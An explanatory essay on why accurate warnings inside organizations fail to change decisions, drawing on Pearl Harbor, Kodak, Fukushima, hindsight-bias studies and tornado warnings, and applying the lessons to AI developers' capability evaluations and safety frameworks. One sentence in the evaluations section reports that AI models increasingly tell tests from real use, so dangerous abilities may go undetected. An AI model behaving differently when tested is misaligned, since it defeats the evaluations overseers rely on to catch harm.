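# Why accurate internal warnings so often fail to change decisions, and how AI developers can make them binding

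## The five steps between a warning and a decision

Researchers in military intelligence, diplomacy, engineering and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) safety have studied how accurate warnings fail. Typically, someone inside an organization correctly foresees a disaster and tells colleagues, but the people in charge carry on as before. In 1986, for example, NASA approved the launch of the space shuttle Challenger after a contractor's engineers had advised against it.

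The companies that build the most capable AI models now face a version of this problem. They test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and employees are usually the first to know when a test finds one. Whether the finding changes anything depends on how others in the company respond.

### Warnings, accurate warnings and changed decisions

A warning is a statement by someone inside an organization that a specific harm is likely unless a decision changes. General unease is not a warning because it names no specific harm, and an instrument reading is not one until a person states what follows from it. A warning also goes further than a report of a hazard. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause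 harm, and a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Operating any large dam is a hazard in that sense. An engineer gives a warning by claiming that a particular dam will probably fail if its owner keeps the reservoir full.

An accurate warning is one that the evidence supported well at the time, whether or not the harm followed. Suppose six in ten dams in the condition the engineer describes fail within a year. The engineer's warning is accurate, even though four in ten such dams will still be standing after a year. A false alarm is a warning of a harm that does not follow, so a warning can be both accurate and a false alarm. A warning can also come true without being accurate, as when a caretaker with no good evidence predicts a collapse every spring and the dam eventually collapses.

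Successful warnings also make the record harder to judge. If the owner lowers the reservoir and the dam stands, nobody can prove that it would have failed, and the episode looks like a false alarm. Skeptics can also point to the base rate, which is how often the harm occurs in comparable situations, before taking the warning into account. Dams seldom fail, so an owner who hears that one is about to fail has some reason to ask for good evidence.

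The choice belongs to whoever holds the decision right, meaning the recognized authority to stop, continue or restart an activity. A warning has changed the decision when that person does something they would not otherwise have done, such as lowering the reservoir or postponing the next filling. Calling a meeting does not count. Outsiders rarely know what the person would otherwise have done, so in practice they compare the action with the plan before the warning. An owner who hears the engineer out, weighs the danger honestly and keeps the reservoir full has not changed the decision but may still have chosen reasonably, so a warning that changed nothing does not by itself prove negligence.

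### The steps at an invented dam

Suppose an engineer is inspecting an earth dam at the end of winter, when the reservoir is nearly full, and finds water coming out of the ground at the foot of the downstream face. Earth dams commonly leak a little, and clear seepage may mean nothing. But this water is cloudy, which suggests that it is carrying soil out of the dam and that a channel may be growing inside. The engineer has noticed the hazard, but five more things have to happen before anyone lowers the reservoir.

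1. She reports it. She might not: the light was poor, last year's wet patch came to nothing, and the person who would read the report is the one who signed off the repairs.
2. The report reaches someone who can act. Her supervisor cannot order the reservoir lowered, so the warning needs escalation, which means passing it to someone with more authority. It can sit in an inbox, or go up the line in a monthly summary as "minor seepage, monitoring."
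3. That person believes it. The director of the water company has to accept that the dam is in danger, perhaps against the word of a consultant who called it sound in the autumn.
4. The warning outweighs the cost of acting. Lowering the reservoir means releasing water that farmers have paid for, just before the dry season. The director may believe the engineer completely and still judge that the dam will probably last until the harvest.
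5. Action follows. The director gives the order, and somebody has to carry it out. The outlet valve may have rusted shut, or the operator may wait for written confirmation that nobody sends.

A failure at any of these points looks the same from outside, because the reservoir stays full, but the remedies differ. Better measurements may persuade a director who doubts the engineer, but they do little to sway one who already believes her and is concerned about the farmers. If the report never left the supervisor's inbox, the director's attitude has not yet affected the outcome.

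*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes a similar four-part chain by the strategist Thomas Mahnken, from the study of military intelligence. An enemy does something, which a state's intelligence services either observe or miss. Analysts then interpret the information correctly or incorrectly. Decision-makers receive the interpretation and choose whether to act, and any action they take may be right or wrong. Mahnken's chain starts earlier than the one at the dam, with the observation itself, and it treats the decision as a single link, whereas the dam example separates belief from cost. His last link also allows for a mistaken action, such as opening the dam's outlets too fast, which can make its wet upstream slope slide.

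Copple's account of December 7, 1941 shows how easily such a chain can break. At 7:02 a.m., about an hour before Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, radar operators on Oahu detected a large group of planes and reported them. The lieutenant on duty took them for American bombers due in from the mainland and told the operators to disregard them, without radioing the aircraft to check. The warning was reported but not believed, because an innocent explanation was available.

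### The arithmetic

Five steps leave a lot of room for loss even when each one works fairly well. Suppose that each succeeds 80 percent of the time, and start with 100 accurate warnings. People report 80 of them. Of those, 64 reach someone who can act, about 51 win belief, about 41 outweigh the cost of acting, and about 33 end in action:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

So an organization that does well at every step, by ordinary standards, would ignore two accurate warnings out of three. Even if every engineer reported everything, only 41 warnings in 100 would get through if the other four steps stayed at 80 percent. For 80 in 100 to get through, each step would have to succeed about 96 percent of the time. A single bad step can also undo good work elsewhere. With four steps at 95 percent and one at 30, only about 24 warnings in 100 would get through.

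The multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, so that passing one does not change a warning's chances at the others. Real steps are unlikely to be independent. If the same 80 of every 100 warnings would pass all five steps, perhaps because they come from engineers whom everybody trusts, the overall rate is 80 percent. If each step would stop a different 20, no warnings get through. The 33 percent figure lies between these extremes and illustrates how losses compound, but it is not an estimate for any actual organization.

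The steps also affect one another because people anticipate the later ones. An engineer who expects the director to dismiss her warning may never report it. An auditor would then find few reports, most of which the director believed, and could wrongly conclude that the director listens well. An organization also wouldn't want every warning to pass, since some rest on poor evidence. The steps are a useful filter if they stop badly supported warnings more often than accurate ones, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that they do.

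### Origins of the question

Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, gave the classic account of this problem in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She called a clue to Japanese intentions a signal, and the mass of irrelevant or conflicting information around it noise. American codebreakers were reading Japan's most secret diplomatic messages, but only a few officials saw them, briefly, and each assumed that the others read them the same way. Three alerts earlier in 1941 had dulled the response to a fourth. Wohlstetter concluded that the United States had the relevant materials but failed to foresee the attack "because of a plethora of irrelevant ones." L. B. Kirkpatrick, in the CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*, admired the analysis but thought that postwar reforms had cured many of the weaknesses it described. Later surprises count against that view,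 including the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973 and the Hamas attack of October 2023, whose plan Israeli intelligence officials had seen and dismissed. Wohlstetter also noted that understanding a signal is not enough, because there is a difference "between perceiving it as a warning, and acting or getting action on it."

That second difference became a topic of its own in research on preventing wars. Specialists agreed that preventing a crisis requires early warning, and George and Holl (1997) examined the gap between receiving a warning and responding to it in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*. Part of the difficulty is that a leader who accepts a warning must then decide what to do about it, so doubting the warning can be easier. Copple notes that scholars credit American intelligence with clear warning of the Korean War, the Tet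 Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which presidents and defense officials largely failed to recognize because they were pursuing other policies. Researchers who forecast civil conflict have since become considerably more accurate, but they still complain that officials make little use of their forecasts. This suggests that inaccuracy was not the main obstacle.

### Evaluations, thresholds and safety frameworks

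An AI company's equivalent of the dam inspection is an evaluation, a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. In an uplift study, a common kind of evaluation, researchers give the same task to people who have access to the model and people who have, say, only the internet, and compare the results. If the task is a laboratory procedure useful for making a pathogen, much better results from the group with the model suggest that it could help someone build a weapon. Evaluations can miss things. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. A worrying score becomes a warning only when someone concludes from it that a particular harm is likely if the company goes ahead, and tells others so.

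A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives an example in its comparison of developers' policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

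A developer sets such thresholds, and the responses to them, in a published policy called a safety framework. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted such a policy that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, though only nine of the policies contained capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting a model's development. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie stronger security and tighter release controls to their thresholds. Bengio and colleagues use the broader term "if-then commitments" for arrangements that specify in advance what someone must do under certain conditions.

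The owner of the dam could make a commitment like that about the seepage. A small weir at the foot of the dam would measure the flow, and the owner could agree with the engineer that the operator will lower the reservoir by two meters if the flow exceeds 50 liters a minute. Exceeding that limit is a trigger, a measurable condition, agreed in advance, that calls for a stated action. The agreement also needs a default, which is what happens if nobody decides in time. For example, the valve could open anyway if the operator cannot reach the director within six hours. If the director ordered the operator to keep the reservoir full after the flow had passed the limit, that would be an override, a decision to carry on despite the trigger.

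AI developers have a harder time writing such a rule because no gauge shows when a model can "significantly help" a novice. People have to judge that from several tests, whose results may conflict. The decision then depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Cloudy water at the foot of the dam may not be enough reason to lower the reservoir if the engineer has to show that the dam is failing, but if the owner has to show that the dam is sound, it is reason enough to lower the reservoir until someone finds out where the soil in the water is coming from.

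## Checking that a past warning was accurate and was ignored

A past case can help explain why people ignore accurate warnings only if the warning was accurate and the people in charge ignored it. Both are hard to establish afterward. After a dam fails, for example, someone usually finds a memo about cloudy water, and readers who know about the flood struggle to see the memo as anything but a warning of the failure. Six questions help check a case, provided the answers come from documents written before the outcome.

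1. What exactly did the person write? Later paraphrases tend to sharpen the words. "Seepage at the foot, recommend monitoring" names no harm and asks for no change of plan, so it isn't a warning.
2. When did they write it? The engineer cannot have changed the decision if her letter arrived after the last day on which the operator could have lowered the reservoir.
3. Who wrote it, and who received it? An inspector's report and a rumor in the canteen deserve different weight, and a director who never saw the report did not ignore it.
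4. How confident was the writer, and on what evidence? "Will probably fail this spring" and "cannot rule out failure" call for different responses.
5. What contrary reports did the recipient have? These include the consultant who called the dam sound in the autumn, and any earlier warnings that came to nothing.
6. What did the recipient do, compared with the plan before the warning?

The last answer shows whether anyone ignored the warning, and the others mostly show whether it was accurate. Memory is a poor substitute for documents for any of these questions. For *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (2022), a study of the film company's decline, Vinokurova and Kapoor interviewed people who had made its decisions, but they also established who had written each document and when, and compared several sources on the same event.

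Some people known for ignored warnings do badly on these questions. Burkett (2017) reviewed *Constructing Cassandra*, a book about people whose warnings the CIA failed to heed. One was John McCone, who directed the agency in 1962 and believed that the Soviet Union would take a risk in Cuba. The agency's experts disagreed and left his view out of an official estimate one month before they found nuclear missiles on the island. But McCone admitted that his belief was a judgment, with little value until hard evidence arrived, so it may not have been an accurate warning even though it came true. Burkett found that none of the book's four cases offered a well-documented person who had predicted exactly what happened and could have changed the outcome. That standard is too strict, since a warning can deserve action without being exact, and Burkett is a staff historian at the agency that the book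 criticizes, but the objection about McCone's evidence still holds.

### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this hindsight bias in his 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. In the first experiment, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage left out the ending. One group estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Four other groups did the same after reading one more sentence, which presented one of the outcomes as what had happened. Each of these groups read a different ending, so three of the four endings were false.

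In one run, with 20 students in each group, the average estimates were as follows.

| Outcome of the war | Students given no ending | Students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran the experiment six times with four different events, which gave 24 comparisons of this kind. In all 24, the students who had read an outcome thought it more likely than those who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reading an outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the increase was largest for the outcomes that had seemed least likely. This is a problem for anyone investigating disasters, which often seem unlikely beforehand.

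The ending also affected which facts the students thought mattered. On a seven-point scale, those who had read no ending gave an average of 4.28 to the sentence saying that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses." Those who believed the British had won gave it 5.78. An investigator can make the same mistake with a file of old memos. Because the dam failed, the memo about cloudy water stands out and the twenty reassuring ones seem irrelevant. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter's earlier observation about Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear."

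Trying to set the outcome aside doesn't help much. In the second experiment, 80 students read the endings and were told to answer as if they hadn't. They still rated the reported outcome an average of 9.2 points higher than uninformed students had. In the third, 94 students who knew the ending guessed how students who didn't would answer, and the gap was 8.7 points. Neither gap was significantly smaller than the one in the first experiment. Fischhoff also describes a study of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, in which people remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened.

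Later replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) found a clear effect using the second experiment's design with 890 participants. Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025) found none, though both added a test for symptoms of depression and they may be reporting the same project. The effect probably exists, but its size is uncertain, and results from students reading a short passage are weak evidence about investigators who spend a year on the files. A bias of ten points would also not make a baseless warning convincing. The bias matters most when the evidence was fairly good and a reasonable manager could have decided either way.

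The best safeguard against hindsight is to give the file, including the contrary reports, to a qualified reader who, like Fischhoff's uninformed group, does not know what happened. This is possible for an obscure pipeline leak but not for Pearl Harbor, because any qualified reader already knows the outcome. For famous cases, the next best evidence is a probability that someone wrote down at the time.

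### Why "so often" is not a measured rate

Even if investigators judge each case fairly, reviewing only the warnings that preceded disasters doesn't show how often a company ignores accurate warnings. Suppose a company that owns many dams receives 100 accurate warnings over several decades. Its managers might act on 90 and ignore 10, with 3 of the 10 neglected dams failing, or act on 20 and ignore 80, with 24 of the neglected dams failing. If no other dams fail, the inquiries will find in both cases that every disaster followed an ignored warning.

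Research on intelligence has the same difficulty. Erik Dahl's policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Preventing Terrorist Attacks* (2008), cites the scholar James Wirtz's "first law of intelligence failure," which holds that after a surprise attack, investigators always find that the relevant intelligence was already in the system. An agency that collects enough reports will nearly always have one that fits the attack, whether or not it usually listens to its analysts.

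Warnings that people heed leave few records. Commissions don't investigate attacks that did not happen, agencies keep quiet about successes to protect their methods, and several public databases of terrorism leave out plots that the authorities stopped early. Governments also have reasons to exaggerate their successes. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) cites a Syracuse University study of five years of American cases against people identified as international terrorists, which found that only about one in five ended in a conviction. The claim that accurate warnings "so often" fail is therefore an impression drawn from investigated disasters. Measuring how often they fail would also require counting the warnings that worked, which inquiries into disasters don't do.

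### Dahl's comparison of prevented and successful attacks

Dahl made a partial count of this kind by collecting 176 failed plots against American targets from 1987 to October 2010. Police, intelligence or security services stopped 128 of them, 15 failed during the attack itself, and the plotters called off nine. The public evidence on the remaining 24 was too thin or contradictory to show why they failed. Of the 89 plots inside the United States that the authorities stopped, informants, undercover agents or tips from the public played a part in stopping 66. Intercepted calls and internet monitoring played a part in 11.

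One of those tips came from an electronics store employee. In January 2006 several men asked the store to copy a videotape onto a disc, and the employee who watched it saw them firing what looked like automatic rifles. He was unsure what it meant and talked it over with his family, and the next day he told his managers and called the police. Officers watched the tape and passed a copy to the FBI, which placed informants among the men and arrested them in May 2007 for planning to attack the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey. At each step somebody took an ambiguous report seriously enough to look further, which required little effort.

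Dahl acknowledges that a list of failed plots cannot show what separates them from successful ones. Informants may also have been watching groups that went on to kill people. Pairs of cases are more useful evidence. A few months after American agencies failed to prevent the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, they stopped a plan to bomb the United Nations headquarters and two tunnels in New York. Dahl argues that the first attack had pushed investigators to look for similar groups and had made senior officials more willing to listen.

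Dahl (2013), in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, extended the method to war by comparing Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway in 1942, where the Americans surprised the Japanese. Intelligence officers presented information to their commanders before both battles, but only Admiral Nimitz, before Midway, accepted it. Dahl concluded that prevention requires precise information about a particular attack and leaders who are willing to act on it. When terrorist attacks succeeded, the reason was more often that nobody had collected information precise enough to use. Dahl disagrees with Wohlstetter's view that the Pearl Harbor signals were there but got lost in the noise. He thinks the specific, tactical signals were largely missing.

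In each pair, the success came after the failure, so leaders may have listened only because they had just suffered an attack. An organization that needs a disaster before it will listen hasn't solved the problem. Burkett notes that when leaders reject a sound warning, Dahl still blames the intelligence for being unclear, and by that standard almost any rejected warning can be called unclear afterward. A rival explanation in Sculerati's review of *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* is that military commanders are used to acting on incomplete information, while police officers need evidence that will stand up in court. Dahl left out terrorist attacks on military targets that could have helped separate the two effects. A later project from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States*, examined both completed and foiled attacks in the United States and allied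 countries from 1993 to 2017, as a fair comparison requires.

Still, Dahl's work gives reason to doubt some of the famous cases. If people heed precise warnings fairly often, the warnings they ignored may have been vaguer than they look today.

### Kodak: an accurate forecast that managers acted on

In the popular story, an engineer at the film company Eastman Kodak built a portable digital camera in 1975, managers suppressed it to protect film sales, and the company went bankrupt in 2012 because it had ignored the shift to digital photography. Scholars had written more than 80 articles and books on Nokia's comparable trouble with smartphones but only a few partial studies of Kodak, so the story went largely unchecked. Vinokurova and Kapoor checked it using annual reports, internal documents and interviews with 27 of the decision-makers.

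Kodak's forecast was very good. By 1978 the company projected that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s, and digital camera sales did catch up with film camera sales in 2002. Kodak's managers also had sensible reasons to hesitate. Sony's electronic camera, demonstrated in 1981, recorded about 280,000 pixels, while a frame of ordinary film held the equivalent of 18 to 20 million, and nobody knew when that gap would close.

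Kodak did not bury the warning. It declined to sell the 1975 camera because of its price, its poor resolution and doubts that customers wanted to see their photographs on a television. But from the early 1980s the company spent about a third of its research budget on digital technology. It built the first sensor with more than a million pixels in 1986 and sold dozens of digital products. It also set up separate digital divisions, paid $5.1 billion for a drug company to diversify, twice hired a chief executive from outside, and looked for a buyer for itself. Kodak lost $440 million on its digital projects in 1997 alone. In 2004 and 2005 it sold more digital cameras in the United States than any competitor.

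Vinokurova and Kapoor find limited evidence of inertia, mostly from the 1970s, and give three other reasons for the failure. Managers measured every new business against film, which was so profitable that nothing else looked worth keeping. They also faced real uncertainty about which products customers would want, and when. And film sales kept growing into the late 1990s while digital products lost money, which made film look safe and digital look like a mistake. In another draft of the study, Vinokurova and Kapoor also cite bad luck, because Kodak's purchase of the drug company set off a wave of mergers that made it harder for Kodak to compete in that industry.

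In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline*, Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's digital division until 2003, also describes managers who saw the change coming. Shih says the trouble was that digital cameras used standard electronic parts that any competent firm could buy, so they could not match film's high margins. Smartphones then took most of the camera market. Shih was one of the 27 interviewees, so this is not independent support, and former managers have an interest in saying the problem was unusually hard. The budgets, patents and products are documented, though, so they do not depend on anyone's memory.

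The strongest disagreement comes from Stephen Waybright, a Kodak engineer from 1983 to 1997. In a comment on Shih's article, he says that by 1993 engineers could easily foresee an online business in sharing and printing photographs, but that Kodak wanted digital products to grow only where they would not take sales from film. This is compatible with Kodak's heavy spending, because a company can invest a great deal in a new technology while avoiding uses that threaten the old one. Kodak's film-and-digital hybrids of the 1990s fit this description. Both sides agree, however, that the forecast reached senior managers, and the spending suggests that they believed it. But the forecast did not indicate which decision would avert the harm, because Kodak could know that film would die without knowing what could replace film's profits. Kodak is therefore a case in which people acted on a warning without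 success.

### TEPCO: a specific estimate that courts still dispute

The missing decision was easier to identify at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. In 2002 a government body published a long-term assessment of earthquake risk. In 2008 the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), used it to estimate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters at the site, well above the ground on which the reactors stood. In March 2011 a tsunami of up to 15 meters flooded the plant, causing a loss of power and explosions. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) gives the predicted height as 15.6 meters and attributes it to the 2002 assessment rather than to TEPCO. The attribution matters more than the ten-centimeter difference, because executives can more easily claim not to have known about a government document than about their own company's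 calculation.

The estimate also led employees to request action. According to *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?* by CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, seismologists and TEPCO employees testified that the company could have predicted such a flood. CNIC adds that the executives on trial had delayed and rejected measures that employees had requested and the company's executive committee had approved.

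It is harder to check whether the warning was accurate, meaning well supported in 2008. TEPCO shareholders sued five former executives, and in July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, then the largest award in Japanese civil litigation. The court found the government's assessment credible enough to require action. Asia Business Daily reported that the court also found flood measures could quite possibly have prevented the worst of the disaster. According to Fortune (2022), the judge said the company's precautions "fundamentally lacked safety awareness and a sense of responsibility." The executives had argued that they had no time to prevent the damage even if they could have predicted it.

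On June 6, 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed the decision. It held that the executives could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size and that the long-term predictions were not "pressing data" that required immediate measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). A criminal court had reasoned similarly in 2019, when it acquitted three of the executives and doubted that the assessment was objectively reliable. The Supreme Court made the acquittals of the two surviving defendants final in March 2025.

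The two civil courts mainly disagree about how strong evidence must be before it obliges anyone to act. The shareholders' lawyer, Hiroyuki Kawai, objected in IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster* that under the High Court's standard nobody could ever be liable, because earthquakes and tsunamis still can't be predicted. He overstates this a little, since the High Court could accept a better-supported or more urgent forecast in a future case. But his objection has force for rare disasters, where good evidence of timing almost never exists and a company that waits for it will still be waiting when the disaster happens.

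The judges in both rulings knew that a wave of about the predicted height had struck, which makes the estimate look more convincing than it was. If this hindsight bias swayed any of them, it swayed them toward liability. That is a reason to examine the 2022 ruling more closely, but it does not show that the High Court weighed the evidence correctly. The near match between the 15.7-meter estimate and the real wave is weak evidence about the quality of the method, since a sound method can miss by several meters and a poor one can come close by luck.

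IMPO reported that the shareholders said they planned to appeal to the Supreme Court. A separate dispute is whether acting would have prevented the accident. In June 2022 the Supreme Court cleared the government of responsibility, and lower courts have followed it. On September 2, 2026 the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to 103 plaintiffs over the evacuations but did not hold the government responsible. *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the court found a substantial possibility that the accident would have happened anyway. If that is right, the government's inaction may have made no difference, but that would not show that TEPCO's executives were right to put off the measures in 2008, when they could not have known how high the wave would be.

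## Deciding how much evidence should be enough to act

The two Tokyo courts that ruled on TEPCO's tsunami estimate disagreed about how strong evidence has to be before someone must act. The right standard depends on how bad the harm would be and how much it would cost to prevent. A manager can sensibly ignore a 5 percent chance that a car park will flood, but close a chemical plant over a 1 percent chance of an explosion.

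The expected-loss rule expresses this as a formula. Act on a warning when

p × L × r > C

Acting is worthwhile when p × L × r is greater than C. Here p is the chance that the hazard is real given the warning, L is the loss if the harm happens, r is the share of that loss that acting would prevent, and C is the cost of acting. So p must exceed the break-even chance, C / (L × r).

Weather forecasters use a simpler version that assumes acting prevents the whole loss. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies it to Aesop's fable. Answering the boy's cry costs six villagers an hour's work each at $10 an hour, or $60 in total, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, or $600. The break-even chance is therefore 60/600, or 10 percent. A sensible boy would cry wolf whenever he thought the chance of a wolf was above 10 percent. As many as nine in ten of his cries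 could then be false alarms, but the villagers stopped responding after two or three.

### A worked example

Suppose a company owns 1,000 old earth dams, and 10 of them will fail within a year unless the company lowers their reservoirs. The base rate is 1 percent. Its engineers issue warnings for 90 percent of the dams that would fail and for 10 percent of the sound ones. That makes 9 correct warnings and 99 false alarms, so a warning is right only 1 time in 12. The figure is low because sound dams outnumber dangerous ones 99 to 1.

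Say that a failure costs $1 billion, that lowering the reservoir prevents 80 percent of that loss on average, and that it costs $10 million in wasted water. The expected saving from acting on a warning is

1/12 × $1 billion × 0.8 ≈ $67 million

The expected loss from ignoring the warning is more than six times the cost of acting, so the director should act even though the warning is probably wrong. Acting is worthwhile if the chance that the warning is right exceeds 1.25 percent.

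The director still needs the inspections to decide. Before inspection, each dam has a 1 percent chance of failing, just below break-even, so lowering all 1,000 reservoirs would cost $10 billion to prevent $8 billion of losses. Lowering only the 108 that the engineers warn about costs $1.08 billion and prevents $7.2 billion of losses. But the director will then see 99 sound dams with half-empty reservoirs and, for most of the other nine, will have no proof that they would have failed.

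### Missed hazards and false alarms

Engineers developed signal detection theory in the 1950s to study electronic signals, and psychologists and doctors later adopted it. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains it with a simplified eye test for glaucoma. In the example, pressure runs from 0 to 40 units in healthy eyes and from 10 to 50 in diseased eyes. A reading between 10 and 40 could come from either, so a doctor who relies on pressure alone has to choose a cut-off and will make mistakes wherever it is set. Lowering the cut-off from 30 to 20 catches more cases of the disease but also wrongly flags more patients without it, and raising it has the opposite effect.

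Their figures for breast cancer screening show the size of the trade-off. A radiologist who calls for further tests whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 5 percent might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. With a 2 percent cut-off, the radiologist might catch 95 and alarm 50. Whether the extra cancers found justify the extra false alarms depends partly on how common cancer is among the women screened. If 5 percent of them have it, the lower cut-off finds 75 more cancers among 10,000 women and alarms 2,850 more healthy women, or 38 for each extra cancer found.

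Only better evidence, such as a better scan or a second measurement, can reduce both kinds of error, because it makes the two groups overlap less. Swets and colleagues therefore measure accuracy separately from the cut-off. Their measure is the chance that a radiologist, given one scan from a woman with cancer and one from a woman without, picks the one from the woman with cancer. A radiologist who guesses scores 50 percent, and one who is always right scores 100 percent. Two safety departments can be equally accurate by this measure but send very different numbers of false alarms, because one issues warnings on less evidence.

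A manager who demands fewer false alarms without improving the evidence is also accepting more missed hazards. American tornado forecasters have both lowered and raised the amount of evidence they require before issuing a warning. Glahn (2005) summarizes an analysis by the meteorologist Harold Brooks, who suggested that forecasters in the late 1990s had begun to warn on weaker evidence. They caught more tornadoes and raised slightly more false alarms. Kennedy, Brooks and Correia (2019), in *NWS Tornado Warnings*, found that from 2012 the share of warnings that were false fell significantly, and so did the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned about.

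The crew of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had switched off the general alarm so that nobody would lose sleep over a false one, an extreme case of risking a missed warning to avoid false alarms (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026, *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*). The rig's well blew out in 2010, killing 11 workers, and the silent alarm may have raised the toll.

### How the best cut-off moves

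Swets and colleagues point out that a decision-maker should accept weaker evidence when the hazard is more common, or when catching it matters more. The expected-loss rule gives the exact cut-off. Measure the strength of a piece of evidence by how many times more often it turns up at dams that will fail than at sound ones. If b is the base rate, the director should act when that strength exceeds

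((1 − b) / b) × C / (L × r − C)

How much evidence should be enough to act on a warning about a dam depends on two things. The first is the odds that the dam is sound before anyone inspects it. The second is how the harm from acting needlessly compares with the net harm avoided by acting when the dam is failing.

The table shows results for four versions of the dam company. It assumes that the evidence at failing dams and at sound dams follows two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one possible cut-off gives the 90 and 10 percent from the worked example. C stays at $10 million and r at 0.8.

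| Base rate | Loss per failure | Strength of evidence needed | Failing dams caught | Sound dams falsely warned about | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 billion | 1.25 | 88% | 9% | 1 in 11 |
| 1% | $10 billion | 0.12 | 98% | 32% | 1 in 33 |
| 5% | $1 billion | 0.24 | 97% | 23% | 1 in 6 |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | 12.6 | 61% | 1% | 1 in 20 |

If a town below the dam made a failure ten times as costly, the company should accept warnings that are wrong 32 times out of 33. If failures were instead ten times rarer, it should demand much stronger evidence and accept that it will miss four in ten failures. A warning from the original inspection, which is nine times as common at failing dams as at sound ones, would no longer be enough. It would be right only 1 time in 112, and acting on it would cost $10 million to save about $7 million on average.

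People are not good at adjusting in this way. In a laboratory experiment by Ugarov and colleagues, 207 participants could spend $5 to protect themselves against losing $20 if a computer drew a black ball. They knew how likely a black ball was, and could bid for a hint about the ball's color after seeing how often the hint would be wrong. False alarms should matter more when black balls are rare, because nearly every draw could then produce one, and missed black balls should matter more when black balls are common. Participants did not fully account for this difference, and they bid too much for poor hints and too little for good ones. The best explanation was that they treated the two kinds of error as the same. If managers do this too, they will tend to require the same standard of proof whatever the stakes and the base rate, and so be slow to act on rare, severe hazards.

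### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Under the rule, the only harm from a false alarm is C. If false alarms also make people less likely to respond to the next warning, as Israel's costly mobilization of May 1973 may have done, the harm is greater than C. Researchers have studied this "cry wolf" effect mostly with tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms in the United States.

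Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that, other things being equal, a tornado was expected to kill 12 to 29 percent more people and injure 14 to 32 percent more where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher. They measured casualties rather than people's responses, so they could only infer that people had ignored the warnings.

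For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed 804 households by telephone within weeks of 17 severe storms. People were less likely to have taken shelter in counties where a larger share of warnings were false. Each extra percentage point in that share was associated with about 5 percent lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing. Yet residents did not seem to know how often their warnings were wrong. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most of these areas were false. People might respond to a false alarm rate they cannot estimate accurately, but the counties may also differ in some other way that affects sheltering. Only 11 percent of the households the researchers tried to reach took part.

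In four surveys of more than 4,000 adults in the southeastern states, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019, *Cry Wolf Effect?*) found that neither the share of false tornado warnings in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had taken protective action. Participants guessed that 39 percent of local warnings were false, when the true average was about 87 percent. Those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. The study could easily have missed a real effect, though, because nearly all the counties had very high shares of false alarms, and in about 30 percent of cases every warning had been false. People may not notice much difference between a county where 85 percent of warnings are wrong and one where 95 percent are.

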